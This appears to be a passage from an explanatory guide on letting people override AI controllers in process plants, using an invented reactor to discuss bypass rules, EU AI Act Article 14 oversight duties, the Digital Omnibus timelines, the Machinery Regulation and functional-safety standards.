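These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate q to a tenth of a percent in an emergency. The comparison still explains why overriding an AI optimiser should be easy and overriding a protective function should be hard, and why MCAS was badly suited to repeating its command. Pushing the nose down by mistake could destroy the aircraft, and so could failing to push it down in a real stall. Because the two errors are similarly harmful, the threshold is near 50%, so neither pilot nor software should have had automatic priority on the evidence of one sensor.

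The direction of the override also matters. Pressing the emergency stop and bypassing the trip both override an automatic decision, but the stop moves the reactor towards safety, so it should need no permission.

### Rules for bypassing protection

Plants sometimes have to disable a protective function, for example to test a probe while production continues. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, allows a plant to keep running with a bypassed device only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. The two kinds of override could work as follows on the reactor.

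| | Overriding the AI optimiser | Bypassing the trip at x = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Any operator, immediately | A supervisor approves another person's written request |
| Duration | Until an operator releases it | A fixed period, such as one shift |
| Replacement protection | The regulatory loop and the trip keep working | Someone watches a separate thermometer and can cut off the feed |
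| Record | The system logs it, and the operator adds the reason later | The log has the reason, approval, start time and confirmed restoration |

The time limit matters because, in the earlier risk calculation, the reactor only just met the company's limit of one runaway in 10,000 years with the trip working. During an eight-hour bypass, only the alarm still reduces the risk, by a factor of 5. With 0.1 demands expected per year, the chance of a runaway during the bypass is 0.1 × (8/8,760)/5, or about 0.00002. That is 18% of the risk the company tolerates in a year, and a week-long bypass would use nearly four years' worth. If the person at the separate thermometer would stop nine runaways in ten, a week would use about 38% of one year's allowance.

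That person may not have time to act if the AI controller can hold full heating, so the plant should also disconnect the controller during the bypass. When the time limit expires, an alarm is often better than automatic restoration, which could trip the reactor while a technician still has the probe out. The AI controller's account should not have permission to request, apply or extend a bypass.

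Even strict rules need an exception for unforeseen emergencies. US nuclear regulations let a plant depart from its licence conditions when the public needs immediate protection and its staff can see no permitted action that would provide it. Someone with at least a senior operator's licence must approve the departure beforehand. This keeps some of the flexibility Boeing wanted for its pilots, but makes a named person responsible for using it.

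### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can override them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider must make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

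These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

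A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, adds that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a vendor retrains an AI controller every few months, the company will have to decide whether an update counts as a significant design change.

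### Which plants the Act covers

For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act includes them because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale (*Recital 55*). Chemical plants are not on the list, so the invented reactor would not qualify this way. An AI component could still qualify through product law, for instance as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an independent assessment.

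The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) would narrow the category further. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft covers only organisations that their governments have designated as critical entities. The same AI controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

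The hardest case is the AI optimiser, the kind of AI controller a plant is most likely to install. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An optimiser that can write r = 22 to the reactor is hard to classify because its purpose is yield, but its failure can drive the reactor past the point of no return, though an independent trip should still stop the runaway.

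The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, suggests that direct control and independent protection both affect whether an AI system is high-risk. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk, partly because separate safety systems keep working. The examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but AI that detects them for an operator to check is not. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also excluded, even though, according to the page, a malfunction could affect grid stability. A company therefore can't rely on labelling its system "optimisation" or "advisory", and will need to trace what happens when the system is wrong.

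### Machinery law and safety standards

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers equipment such as pumps, compressors and robots, and its control-system requirements are in some ways more concrete than Article 14. A hardware or software fault must not create a hazardous situation. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the limits of a safety function in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The Regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions made by software. Emergency stops must supplement other safeguards, not replace them.

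The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements come from the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so the Regulation will probably include a version of that article's oversight duty. Until then, manufacturers have the Regulation's rules on control systems but not its full set of AI rules.

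Engineers also lack settled standards for meeting these duties. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, but no such standard yet covers human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed two deadlines. They have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

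Functional-safety standards describe the problem better than they solve it. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software above the lowest of its four integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI by how it is used and how well existing safety methods can cover it. An AI optimiser outside the safety function can still affect safety indirectly, for example by sending the reactor towards its trip more often. If engineers separate the optimiser well enough to remove that influence, the report places it in a less demanding category. The report gives no procedure for certifying a neural network as a trip. Standards bodies have been developing a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements.

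### From a legal right to a safe override

In all three accidents, people had some right to override the machine, but that right prevented none of them. One interviewee in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Article 14 covers part of this by requiring that people can understand, monitor and stop the system. It does not set a response time, and some of its wording fits a fast physical process poorly. An operator can reverse a bad setpoint, but this will not bring the reactor back once it has passed the point of no return. Similarly, if the stop button only switches the AI controller off and leaves u = 0, the AI system halts safely but the reactor loses its cooling, as in the earlier example of an abrupt handover. The button has to start the fallback controller's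 full cooling, so the plant's engineers must define a safe state for the reactor as well as for the software.

The legal duty is still useful because it obliges suppliers of high-risk systems to provide controls that a plant might otherwise find missing during an emergency, and it gives the buyer grounds to ask how they work. But a button can meet every requirement in Article 14 and still be useless to an operator who needs five minutes and has only 4.7, so the company still has to test the controls in unannounced drills, with the feed warm and the alarms sounding.
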